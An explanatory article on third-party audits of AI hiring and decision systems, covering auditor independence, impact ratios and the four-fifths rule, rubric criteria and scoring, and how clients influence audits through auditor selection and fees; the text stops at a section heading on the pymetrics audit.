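# Third-Party Audits of AI Decision Systems: How Rubrics Are Designed, Disclosed and Challenged by Clients

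## What is a third-party audit of an AI decision system?

In a third-party audit of an AI decision system, outsiders check the system against a set of stated requirements and report whether it meets them. Companies and public bodies use these systems to screen job applicants, estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and remove posts from social media. Hiring is the easiest example because discrimination law already covers it and the arithmetic is simple.

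Suppose a software company, the vendor, sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks them. An employer buys the tool and interviews only the people near the top of the list. An auditor then examines the tool for either the vendor or the employer, and that organisation is the client. People in the field also say "auditee", which is a better word when the organisation did not hire the auditor. A regulator enforces the law against discrimination and, in some places, a law that makes the audit compulsory. The applicants have the most at stake, and they may not know that software ranked them.

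*Auditing algorithms* (2022), published by four British regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, says that a system's developer usually knows more about it than the organisation deploying it, which knows more than the regulator or the people affected. An auditor with specialist knowledge can narrow that gap by examining the system and reporting to the others.

Researchers disagree about what counts as an audit. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, include any independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, provided that its aim is accountability. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, define a stricter "criterion audit", in which the expectations come from a law or a recognised standard, the criteria are public, and the auditor reaches a verdict. A newspaper's investigation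 of a hiring tool would meet only the broader definition. Many other assessments called audits would also fail the stricter one. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor and that their criteria varied widely.

### From criteria to an opinion

A criterion is a condition that the auditor can check against evidence and judge met or not met. "The client has defined the dataset it used to test for bias" is a criterion, but "The tool treats candidates fairly" is not, because two competent auditors could read the same records and disagree about what they were looking for. Lam and colleagues include a criterion similar to the first in their list of fourteen for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring tools. Eight of the fourteen cover the statistical analysis of the tool's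 results, three cover whether somebody in the client's organisation is accountable for the risk of bias, and three cover the client's own assessment of that risk.

Such a list becomes a rubric once it has rules for scoring each criterion and combining the results. Under Lam and colleagues' rules, a system complies only if it satisfies every criterion. A rubric could instead award points, in which case a strong score on governance might make up for a weak one on bias.

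For each criterion, the auditor records a finding, which is a judgement together with the evidence for it. If the client submits a calculation, the auditor might watch an employee repeat it before accepting the result. The auditor then draws an overall conclusion from the findings, called the audit opinion, and states a level of assurance, which is how much confidence the auditor claims in that opinion. Financial auditors distinguish "reasonable" assurance, which is high but not absolute, from "limited" assurance, which rests on less work. Lam and colleagues apply both terms to AI.

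AI auditors may not yet be able to offer either. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum concluded in 2022 that an audit without commonly agreed standards can provide only advice. Audit opinions also go out of date quickly. Some developers retrain their models every week or even every day, the Forum noted, and earlier measurements may no longer hold after retraining.

### Who does the auditing

The auditor's relationship with the client affects what the auditor can see and how far outsiders can trust the result. Five arrangements are common, and audits of hiring tools include examples of three.

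In an internal audit, an organisation's own staff examine the system. They can usually see the code and data, and can take problems straight to the people able to fix them, but their employer seldom publishes their findings. One exception became news in 2018, when Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022, *Who Audits the Auditors?*).

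In a client-paid audit, the vendor or employer hires an outside firm. HireVue, which sells candidate-screening software, hired the consultancy ORCAA, whose auditors reviewed documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. HireVue then required readers of the final report to accept a non-disclosure agreement, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting the results.

Cooperative academic audits are similar. University researchers examine the system with the company's help and publish in a scholarly venue. Christo Wilson, Alan Mislove and others audited the screening company pymetrics this way, inspecting its code and testing it on deliberately biased data. They published their method and results in full, far more than HireVue released. But pymetrics had funded the study, and several of its employees were co-authors. When the company marketed the work as a "third-party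 audit", researchers objected in an open letter.

An uninvited audit is done without the company's consent. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, by comparing its predictions with what defendants did over the following two years. It found that the tool falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. Uninvited auditors owe the company nothing, but they have less access and must work from whatever data they can collect from outside. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe a model without permission also risk legal threats or losing the access they had.

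Regulators can also carry out audits and, unlike the other auditors, have the legal power to demand information. Australia's competition authority inspected the travel site Trivago's algorithms and found that they favoured hotels paying higher commissions over those offering the cheapest rates.

Researchers disagree about whether an auditor paid by the organization it audits counts as third-party or external. Costanza-Chock and colleagues reserve "third-party" for auditors who have no contract with the audited organization, and call paid contractors second parties. Birhane and colleagues also sort auditors by contract, so they classify even the "independent auditors" that large online platforms must hire under the EU's Digital Services Act as internal. Lam and colleagues count a paid auditor as external if rigorous safeguards prevent conflicts of interest, as is normal in financial auditing.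 Laws that mandate audits generally use this wider sense. Costanza-Chock and colleagues also use it when they describe New York City's law as requiring third-party audits.

So the disagreement is over whether safeguards can cancel the effect of the auditor's fee. Possible safeguards include a ban on selling the client other services, legal liability for false assurance, and government selection of the auditor. Lam and colleagues wrote their paper while at BABL AI, a firm that sells audits of this kind, so they have both practical knowledge and a stake in the answer.

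### Audits and impact assessments

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured account of whom a system may affect and how, usually written by the organisation that builds or uses the system. Several governments have adopted or proposed schemes for them. For the hiring tool, the employer might list the groups of applicants the ranking could disadvantage, explain how serious each harm would be, and describe what it plans to do about them.

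An impact assessment has an open-ended output, such as a ranked list of risks, and no particular list counts as a pass or a fail. An audit ends in a verdict against criteria fixed beforehand, and Lam and colleagues argue that outsiders need that verdict before they can act. An auditor may also check the assessment itself. Three of the fourteen criteria for New York require the client to have completed a risk assessment, identified the relevant risks of bias, and evaluated them appropriately. The British regulators, however, treat "audit" as an umbrella term and list impact assessment among its methods.

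### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Audits of hiring tools lean heavily on one number. The selection rate of a group is the share of its applicants who advance, and the impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is

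0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

Under the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in the 1970s, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, an early quantitative study, reports that the guidelines apply where a group's rate is "less than four-fifths" of the highest, so a ratio of exactly 0.8 does not qualify. If the tool had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78, below the threshold. With ten applicants of each sex instead of a hundred, advancing five men and four women also gives 0.8, but advancing one fewer woman lowers the ratio to 0.6. The ratio does not show how much of a gap is due to chance, so Lam and colleagues add a separate criterion for statistical significance.

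The rule is a "general rule of thumb", as the law firm Duane Morris's *EEOC Litigation Review* (2024) puts it, and not the legal test of discrimination. Under the US employment law doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* describes three steps in a claim. The person suing must first show that a practice has a disparate effect. The employer may then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. An impact ratio bears only on the first step, and neither a low ratio such as 0.7 nor a higher one such as 0.85 settles whether a practice is unlawful.

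The rule's official standing in the United States is also weakening. On 9 June 2026 the Department of Justice issued an opinion that the federal guidelines containing it are unconstitutional, and the federal government's personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, planned to rescind parts of the guidelines. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still face disparate-impact claims. New York City's law requires the publication of impact ratios whatever happens to the federal threshold.

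### Why an audit is not accountability

People often use "accountable" as praise, to mean responsible or well run. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens distinguishes this from a narrower sense, in which accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor must answer. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, he writes that the actor must explain and defend what it has done, the forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences if the judgement is unfavourable. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies this to AI and argues that there is no accountability if the forum cannot impose a sanction.

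If an auditor finds that the hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.6 and reports this only to the vendor, the vendor can ignore it. If the same report goes to an employer who can cancel the contract, or to a regulator who can impose a fine, the vendor has to answer for the result. Diakopoulos (2026) makes the general point in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit produces information, which forums must then work to understand and use.

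An auditor resembles a forum in some respects, since auditors question the client and pass judgement. But a private auditor cannot fine the client or take the tool out of service. The auditor's strongest measure is an adverse opinion, which hurts the client only if customers, applicants or officials respond to it. Birhane and colleagues gathered 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalism, government, law firms and elsewhere, and found that only a subset led to results such as a redesigned product or a new regulation. People whom the British regulators consulted complained of the same problem, and blamed it particularly on affected people having no means of redress.

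An audit could improve a hiring tool even if no one imposes a sanction, because organisations that expect an unfavourable judgement may change their conduct before anyone delivers it, as Bovens observed of public bodies. However, the vendor must still have some reason to fear a sanction.

### Five kinds of client challenge

If accountability includes discussion between the actor and the forum, the client must have some chance to reply. A client challenge is a formal objection by the organisation under audit, and challenges differ in what they dispute.

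| Challenge to | What the client disputes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which system, period or group of people the auditor examines | The vendor wants the audit to cover its ranking software but not the employer's choice of cut-off. |
| Facts | The accuracy of the evidence | The auditor counted 39 women who advanced, and the records show 40. |
| Application | How the auditor applied a criterion that the client accepts | The client accepts the impact ratio but argues that "selected" should mean hired, not invited to interview. |
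| Criterion | Whether the criterion is a sound test at all | The client argues that an impact ratio is misleading because it ignores differences in qualifications. |
| Publication | What the auditor releases, to whom and when | The client wants the ratios withheld as commercially sensitive. |

A small correction can change an audit's result. In the factual example, adding one woman raises the ratio from 0.78 to 0.8, which the rule no longer flags. Lam and colleagues would let the client review the report before publication, but only for strictly factual errors and for omissions that may have materially affected it. Confidentiality agreements often settle disputes about publication before the audit begins.

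A company facing an uninvited audit generally has no chance to correct a draft before publication, so it replies in public and tends to attack the method. It may mean that the auditor miscounted, misapplied a sound measure, or used the wrong measure. Records can settle a dispute over counting, but a dispute over the measure has to be decided by someone with the authority to set it, and an uninvited audit may have no such person.

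## How does an auditor turn a law or principle into criteria and scores?

Laws and ethical principles rarely specify exactly what an auditor should check. New York City's hiring law requires an audit to assess a tool's disparate impact by race, ethnicity and sex, but the auditor must still decide whether the client chose suitable data, measured the right stage of hiring and adequately explained any low impact ratios. A principle such as "the system should not harm people unfairly" leaves even more for the auditor to decide. The auditor makes these choices before scoring anything, and they can determine the result.

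Of two published designs, one starts with the interests of the people a system affects and the other with the text of a law. Three researchers worked on both.

### Starting from people's interests

*The algorithm audit* (Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, 2021) defines an ethical audit as an assessment of an algorithm's negative impact on the rights and interests of stakeholders, meaning anyone its use could affect. The auditor must also identify what causes the harm.

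Before scoring anything, the auditor describes the context: who uses the output, whether a person can intervene, and how well the training data represent the people the system scores. A lending tool may harm minority applicants through biased statistics, but the greater harm may come from how a loan officer uses its score. Two identical algorithms used in different contexts can therefore receive very different audit results.

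The auditor then lists the stakeholders' interests and scores the algorithm on thirteen "metrics". These include accuracy, explainability, data security and societal bias, which means systematically favouring or disadvantaging a group in a way that reflects a bias in society. A score can be a written assessment, a number from 1 to 5, or a category such as bad, indifferent or good.

A "relevancy matrix" connects the metrics to the interests. For each pair, the auditor asks how much a poor result on the metric would threaten the interest. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a fictitious algorithm that grades students' essays, using two metrics and two interests:

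| Student's interest | Societal bias | Transparency of data use and collection |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low relevance | High relevance |
| Non-discrimination | High relevance | Medium relevance |

Societal bias has low relevance to privacy because a biased grading algorithm does little to expose a student's data. Privacy depends heavily on whether students know what happens to their data and consent to it. Their knowledge and consent also have some relevance to discrimination, because the vendor might use students' essays to update the algorithm and compound an existing bias.

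Suppose the auditor finds that the grader performs badly on societal bias and well on data transparency. Societal bias is highly relevant to non-discrimination, so the auditor flags that interest. It has little relevance to privacy, so the auditor does not flag privacy. A regulator would look for flags only among the interests it has legal authority to protect, while a company managing its own risks would want every flag explained.

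Keeping the scores separate from the matrix lets different teams work on each and lets an auditor reuse the matrix for another algorithm in a similar setting. But the separation is not always possible. To score an algorithm's potential for abuse, for example, an auditor has to consider whose interests an abuser would harm, and Brown and colleagues concede that this metric does not fit the separation neatly.

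The larger gap is in the scoring. Brown and colleagues wrote that every such assessment needs a standardised rubric, but they left the rubrics to later work. If two auditors agreed on every cell of the matrix but disagreed about whether the essay grader's bias is "bad" or "indifferent", the design would give them no way to settle it.

In later work from the same team, *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, Hasan, Brown and colleagues (2022) describe how they assessed systems for paying clients. They estimated the magnitude and likelihood of each potential harm and multiplied the two. A harm rated 8 out of 10 with a 5% chance of occurring would score 0.4, the same as a harm rated 2 with a 20% chance. They then compared the result with the nearest alternative that did not use AI, such as recruiters reading the applications themselves. An auditor can use this method to rank harms, but the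 ratings still depend on the assessor's judgement. Hasan and colleagues also distinguish this advisory work from an independent audit.

### Starting from a statute

For their criterion audit in New York, Lam and colleagues drew on the law's text and on their own experience of testing algorithms.

A client must make decisions, many of them discretionary, to produce the impact ratios that the law requires. The criteria are designed to reveal those decisions. The table paraphrases all fourteen criteria and gives the question behind each.

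| Question | What the client must have done |
|---|---|
| **Disparate impact analysis** | |
| Which software is under examination? | Defined the tool |
| Whose applications did the client analyse? | Defined and described the dataset |
| Which groups can the data distinguish? | Defined the demographic categories |
| What counts as success for an applicant? | Defined positive and negative outcomes |
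| How do outcomes become a rate? | Defined a selection rate or scoring rate |
| Which group does best? | Identified the favoured and disfavoured groups |
| How far behind are the others? | Disclosed an impact ratio for every disfavoured group |
| Could chance explain the gap? | Calculated statistical significance under the federal guidelines |
| **Governance** | |
| Who answers for the risk of bias? | Made a person or committee accountable |
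| What must they do? | Defined their duties clearly |
| Have they done it? | Shown evidence that they carried out those duties |
| **Risk assessment** | |
| Has the client looked for possible harms? | Completed a risk assessment |
| Did it look in the right places? | Identified the relevant risks of bias |
| Did it weigh them properly? | Evaluated those risks appropriately |

The scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. It applies to tools that give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no.

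The audit has five stages. The auditor first learns how the system works through a questionnaire or interviews. The client then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary view of whether they are enough. Next, the auditor checks that the evidence is true, for instance by examining communication logs, and reaches a final opinion. The published report must state at least whether the client met each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion. Finally, the system receives a certificate recording whether it passed or failed.

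### How much judgement remains

Under the fourteen criteria are 38 more detailed sub-criteria, which specify the evidence. Some leave the auditor almost no discretion. For statistical significance, the client must use a two-sample z-test when the sample has 30 or more people and Fisher's exact test when it has fewer. The z-test divides the gap between two selection rates by the variation that chance alone would produce:

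z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups together. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women, z is about 1.57, below the conventional threshold of 1.96, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If it advances 500 of 1,000 men and 390 of 1,000 women, the impact ratio is still 0.78, but z is about 4.95, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. Two competent auditors with the same records should get the same impact ratio and z.

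Other sub-criteria depend on the auditor's judgement. Under Q.D.1, the evidence "shall show justification for why this definition of positive outcome is appropriate". A client might submit a memo explaining why it counted invitations to interview instead of job offers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 men and 40 women get interviews, and 10 men and 5 women get jobs. The impact ratio for women is 0.8 for interviews and 0.5 for jobs. The client can argue that the tool only selects people for interview, and that the wider gap in hiring reflects the decisions of human interviewers. An auditor might accept this, or reply that the interviewers saw the tool's scores and relied on them. Lam and colleagues leave the choice to an auditor with expertise in data science and experience of algorithmic bias.

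Twelve of the 38 sub-criteria require the client to justify something in this way. One of them requires the client to justify why a group is disadvantaged when its impact ratio is below 0.8. A tool with a ratio of 0.6 and a persuasive explanation can satisfy this sub-criterion, while a tool with a ratio of 0.78 and no explanation cannot. The audit therefore mainly tests whether the client has analysed its tool properly, and a pass does not mean that the tool treats groups equally.

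### Criteria that go beyond the law

Six of the fourteen criteria, covering governance and risk assessment, have no counterpart in the law's text. Lam and colleagues argue that they are prerequisites because an auditor cannot vouch for a client's impact ratios without knowing how the client controls the risk of bias and decides which harms matter.

They give the example of a hiring tool that displays candidates in pages. Recruiters are much more likely to contact people on the first page, and the client identifies this as a source of bias in its risk assessment. The auditor checking the impact ratios then has reason to ask whether the client measured the right outcome. If the tool labels equal shares of men and women "qualified" but puts mostly men on page one, a ratio based on the label would not show the disparity.

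The example is a good argument for the risk-assessment criteria because the assessment changes what the auditor measures. The case for the governance criteria is weaker. Making a committee accountable for bias does not change the calculations, and Lam and colleagues rely on industry guidance and their belief, from experience, that companies without such a committee manage the risk poorly. A client could reasonably object that the city never required a committee.

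BABL AI, the audit firm where Lam and colleagues work, has used this framework for New York audits since 2022. More criteria give an auditor more work to sell, but strict criteria can drive clients to a more lenient competitor.

The disparate impact criteria also take their racial categories and their standard for statistical significance from the disputed federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. An auditor could keep using those methods if the guidelines were withdrawn, but would have to defend them on their merits.

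### Testing the system or checking the client's tests

An auditor can gather evidence in two ways. In a direct assessment, the auditor gets access to the model and runs the tests, or interviews the people the model affects. In indirect verification, the client runs the tests and the auditor examines how well they were done. Lam and colleagues wrote their fourteen criteria for indirect verification.

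Direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping because the auditor does not have to rely on the client's account. But it requires a lot of data. Hasan and colleagues say that test data should resemble the conditions in which the system operates, include self-reported race and gender, and cover enough people from each group for a statistically significant result. Small vendors often have no set of real CVs that meets these requirements.

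Indirect verification is cheaper, especially for a client that has dozens of algorithms and its own audit staff. Lam and colleagues also argue that it can make the auditor more independent, because auditors who run the tests themselves may not judge their own work impartially. This argument has some merit, but indirect verification depends on the auditor noticing what the client left out. If the client excluded incomplete applications, and women submitted more of those, an auditor who repeats the calculation on the client's file will get the same misleading ratio.

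Auditors can combine the methods, as Hasan and colleagues did in their bias assessments. They ran some tests themselves and documented others that the client had run. For the hiring tool, an auditor could review the client's full analysis and then test the tool on fresh applications.

Accountants make a similar distinction in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, the general standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) for assurance on subjects other than past financial information. In an "attestation engagement", someone else measures the subject and the practitioner checks the result, while in a "direct engagement" the practitioner does the measuring. The standard permits reasonable or limited assurance for either, so checking the client's tests does not necessarily mean a lower level of confidence. It also makes whoever did the measuring responsible for having a reasonable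 basis for the result, which the practitioner's later report cannot replace.

### What makes a criterion suitable

ISAE 3000 also contains five tests for the criteria. They are easiest to understand when applied to a simple criterion, such as "the impact ratio for women is at least 0.8".

- **Relevance.** The criterion must produce information that helps the report's intended users make decisions. An employer choosing a hiring tool would want to know this ratio.
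- **Completeness.** The criteria must not omit factors that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions. This criterion fails if it stands alone, because it covers neither race nor age.
- **Reliability.** Different practitioners must be able to apply the criterion reasonably consistently in similar circumstances. They can do so here only if another criterion fixes what "selected" means.
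- **Neutrality.** The resulting information must be free from bias. A client that calculated the ratio for both interviews and job offers, and then chose the definition with the better result, would violate this.
- **Understandability.** The intended users must be able to understand the result. Many readers would need to be told that 0.8 compares two rates and does not mean that 80% of women got through.

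The standard rules out "vague descriptions of expectations", so "the tool treats candidates fairly" would not qualify as a criterion. The tests can also conflict. An auditor could make a rubric more reliable by deleting every item that requires judgement, but the rubric might then be incomplete because it lacks a risk assessment. The IAASB leaves the relative importance of the tests to professional judgement.

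Accountants may presume that criteria are suitable if they are relevant to users' needs and come from a law, or from a recognised body of experts that followed a transparent process. Accountants may also use criteria from a scholarly publication, but can't presume that those are suitable. The presumption could therefore cover New York's requirement to calculate impact ratios, but not Lam and colleagues' governance criteria. If a client insists on unsuitable criteria, an accountant following the standard must turn down the assurance work unless a law requires the accountant to do it.

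### Combining the findings

Auditors who agree on every finding can still reach opposite opinions if they combine the findings differently. Suppose an auditor scores a hiring tool from 0 to 10 on five criteria and treats 6 or more as "met". The client has calculated impact ratios for men and women and for each racial group, but not for combinations such as Black women.

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Met? | Weight × score |
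|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable, recent data | 20% | 9 | Yes | 1.8 |
| Impact ratios for every group | 30% | 4 | No | 1.2 |
| Statistical significance | 10% | 8 | Yes | 0.8 |
| Accountable person | 20% | 9 | Yes | 1.8 |
| Risk assessment | 20% | 9 | Yes | 1.8 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **7.4** |

The tool fails if the client must meet every criterion, but passes if the weighted average must be at least 7. The missing ratios have the largest weight in the rubric, but good paperwork on other criteria makes up for them. With the other weights kept in proportion, the tool would fail the averaging rule only if the ratios counted for more than 38% of the total.

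Whoever sets the weights strongly influences the result. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), a rubric for comparing commercial AI platforms, scores each platform from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions and adds the scores with equal weights. The paper describes equal weights as defensible for a general overview of the market, but recommends weights suited to the workload when a company is deciding what to adopt.

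Lam and colleagues' all-or-nothing rule suits a legal requirement, since a company that breaks one part of a law cannot normally excuse itself by exceeding another. But the rule gives the same verdict to a client with one minor failure as to a client with ten serious ones, and it makes the verdict sensitive to mistakes. Suppose that a client really does satisfy all fourteen criteria, and that the auditor has a 2% chance of wrongly failing it on each, independently of the others. The chance of at least one wrongful failure is

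1 − 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 0.25,

so one fully compliant client in four would fail. An average is less sensitive to a single mistake, but it can also conceal a real defect. An auditor could compromise by making some criteria compulsory, such as the impact ratios, and averaging the rest.

### Pass or fail, or a grade?

The scale for each criterion also affects how much auditors agree. Hasan and colleagues use "audit" for an evaluation that finds a system compliant or non-compliant, and "assurance" for one that may award a score or grade. They add that the non-binding principles behind many graded evaluations can be harder to apply objectively and consistently.

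Pass-or-fail scoring exaggerates small disagreements between auditors near the pass mark and hides large ones when both scores fall on the same side of it. For example, two auditors might privately rate the same risk assessment out of ten, with a pass mark of 6, but record only a pass or a fail. If they rate it 5 and 6, they nearly agree, yet one fails the client and the other passes it. If they rate it 6 and 10, they differ widely, yet both record a pass.

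Grades preserve this information but add more boundaries to disagree about. A four-level scale has three boundaries, and each needs a definition. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous AI agents, human reviewers checked the scoring rubrics and found that the remaining problems typically involved poorly specified boundaries for partial credit or criteria whose scope could have been more explicit.

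In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), raters graded simulated medical consultations. They agreed moderately on the overall score, with a coefficient of 0.57, where 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed more about which consultations were better than about the exact score each deserved. This is a concern for a client with a fixed pass mark, because two auditors can rank it identically against its competitors while one passes it and the other fails it. Averaging two raters' scores raised the reliability to 0.73, which suggests that a second auditor is worth paying for when grades matter.

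*DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for software documentation, reports that an AI model's pass-or-fail verdicts matched a human reference on 310 of 330 criteria, or 93.9%. One of the researchers had already resolved the disagreements in that reference, so the figure measures how often the model matched a settled human answer, not how often two people scoring separately agreed. It therefore does not show that binary scales are more reliable than graded ones.

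Raw agreement percentages also make binary scales look more reliable than they are. Two auditors who each passed 90% of criteria at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance.

The wording of a criterion can matter as much as its scale. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) used general criteria for all consultations and criteria for particular medical cases that defined what earned 0, 1 or 2 points. Agreement between scorers varied more on the general criteria. An auditor should therefore expect more disagreement over "the client manages bias responsibly" than over "the client tested this version of the tool within the past year".

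Rubric designers can find weak criteria before they use them. For *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial AI agents, two evaluators independently score the same work, and the designers reword or remove any criterion on which the evaluators seldom agree. An audit firm could do the same by having two auditors score one client's documents, but it would need to keep each auditor's scores. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* has no measure of how far its raters agreed, because their separate scores were not kept. Separate scores can also help reveal a halo effect, in which a good general impression of a company raises its marks on unrelated criteria.

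### A rubric with four levels

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graded rubric called a maturity matrix. It covers a system from the decision to build it to monitoring after release. Each row has one grade for the process the organisation followed and another for the outcome. The grades are Lagging, Basic, Intermediate and Industry-Leading.

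The row on monitoring shows how the levels work. A team is Lagging if it has not thought about how to monitor the system, and Basic if its plan misses something critical, such as whether the necessary data will remain available. It is Intermediate if the plan covers everything critical, including data quality, the system's outputs and its broader effects. To be Industry-Leading, the team must also plan regular interviews with users and the people affected. An auditor could place most organisations on this scale with little difficulty.

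Other rows are vaguer. On technical feasibility, a project gets a Basic grade for its outcome if it still needs "many steps" that the team could "somewhat" plausibly complete, and an Intermediate grade if it needs "some steps" that the team could reasonably be expected to complete. Two auditors could easily disagree about which of these grades a project should get.

To combine the grades, Kim and colleagues use the lowest one. The auditor rates each stage of the system's life as follows:

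| Lowest result in the stage | Rating for the stage |
|---|---|
| The auditor lacked the access needed to grade something | 1: inadequate access |
| Lagging | 2: does not meet baseline expectations |
| Basic | 3: meets the baseline, but without evidence of best practice |
| Intermediate or Industry-Leading | 4: meets best practice |

The lowest stage rating then becomes the rating for the whole system. A company with one Lagging grade on monitoring and excellent grades everywhere else gets a 2. The detailed grades show the company where it needs to improve, but its strengths cannot offset a serious weakness. It also gains nothing by withholding records, because missing access leads to the worst rating. A system can earn the top rating, a 4, without a single Industry-Leading grade.

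Members of the research team tried this rubric on only two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a private company, which had already taken it out of service. The other was a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, which was still testing it. The team interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, and the interviews uncovered problems with both. The company had built its tool under pressure from leaders who wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. At the housing agency, a staff member who used the tool wanted concrete information about its effects but had no way to get it.

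However, the team did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so the trial is much more informative about the process grades than the outcome grades. Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance also gave their views on the framework after a ten-minute presentation. Most found it sound, but three warned of errors, including some caused by inconsistent judgements between assessors, and one said the errors could be "quite severe". Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory. They did not test whether separate auditors would give the same system the same grades, which would be the obvious next step. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services.

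### What standards bodies have settled

An official set of criteria would save auditors much of this work, but the accounting profession has not produced one for AI systems. Kim and colleagues note that evaluators are converging on the EU's AI Act and the risk-management framework of the US standards agency NIST, but consider both too broad to use as concrete criteria. They describe ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as mainly for organisations' internal use.

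The IAASB has yet to decide whether to write a new standard on assurance for specific subjects other than sustainability. In a summary of its March 2026 meeting, IAASB (2026) reported that it would begin gathering information on such assurance and would discuss the first feedback in September. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the digital tagging of company reports as an example of such a subject, but does not mention AI or set a date for a new standard.

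Sustainability reporting offers a precedent for a dedicated standard. Accountants used to check companies' sustainability reports under ISAE 3000, but the IAASB then wrote ISSA 5000 to replace it for that purpose, as FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard* explains. In the United States, Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects* reports that the board plans to update its core standards for this kind of work to meet demand in "emerging areas of practice", such as sustainability.

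New rules on the use of outside experts will affect AI work sooner. IAASB (2026) has amended several standards, including ISAE 3000, for assurance work that begins on or after 15 December 2026. An accounting firm that brings in a data scientist to examine a hiring tool would have to follow the new rules, which cover how the firm uses the expert but not which criteria the expert should apply.

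## How can the client shape an audit before any finding exists?

Before the auditor records any findings, the client has usually chosen the auditor, agreed the fee and helped decide what the audit will cover. A strict rubric has little effect if the client can hire an auditor with an easier one. Even if no one is dishonest and every finding is accurate, another auditor working on different terms might have found something worse.

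### Choosing and paying the auditor

A vendor that wants an audit of its hiring tool can ask several firms how they work before signing with one. If one firm runs its own tests and another only reads the vendor's documents, the vendor can pick the second without asking for a favourable opinion. Audit firms know that they risk losing work if they are stricter than their competitors. Clients keep this choice even under some laws that make audits compulsory. Large online platforms select their own auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act, and employers in New York City select theirs and also decide whether the law covers their tool.

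The client can also influence the auditor through the fee, most directly if it depends on the result. A fixed fee still leaves some pressure, because the auditor may hope for another contract next year or for consulting work. *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, a paper from the American think tank Brookings, argues that auditors' need to sell their services will ultimately decide which of them survive, however much they care about professional standards.

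Companies pay their financial auditors too, so payment by the client cannot be the whole problem. Brookings describes several forces that counteract the influence of this payment on financial auditors. An auditor that misses a fraud loses investors' trust, as Ernst & Young did over about $2 billion of alleged fraud at its client Wirecard. Professional standards limit auditors' choices. Accountants are also liable for fraud they enable through negligence, and a public board oversees them.

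AI auditors face little of this pressure. A vendor seldom goes bankrupt because its tool discriminates, since the harm falls on scattered applicants, each of whom would need data about many others to prove it. If a court later finds that an approved tool discriminated, the auditor shares the liability only if the contract provides for it. Such pressure sometimes fails even in finance, as it did in the Wirecard case, and Brookings concedes that the American oversight board has made little use of its powers.

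### Screening clients before the audit

Security auditors often sell a "readiness assessment", a preliminary review in which they tell a client which requirements it would fail. AI auditors can offer the same service. A client that learns of a problem this way may fix it before the formal audit, which benefits applicants. It may also postpone or abandon the audit without outsiders knowing.

A readiness review can raise an auditor's pass rate by persuading weaker vendors either to withdraw or to repair their tools first. Suppose that 100 vendors want an audit and 40 would pass, so that auditing them all would give a pass rate of 40%. If the review persuades 50 of the 60 weaker vendors to withdraw, the auditor passes 40 of the remaining 50 and can advertise an 80% pass rate, although no tool has improved. If those 50 vendors instead repair their tools and return, the pass rate is 90% because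 the tools are better. Outsiders could distinguish the two cases only if they knew how many clients started, how many withdrew and what the others changed.

Screening also gives the audit firm an interest in the result. If the firm fails a client that followed its advice, it admits that the advice was bad.

### The terms of the pymetrics audit

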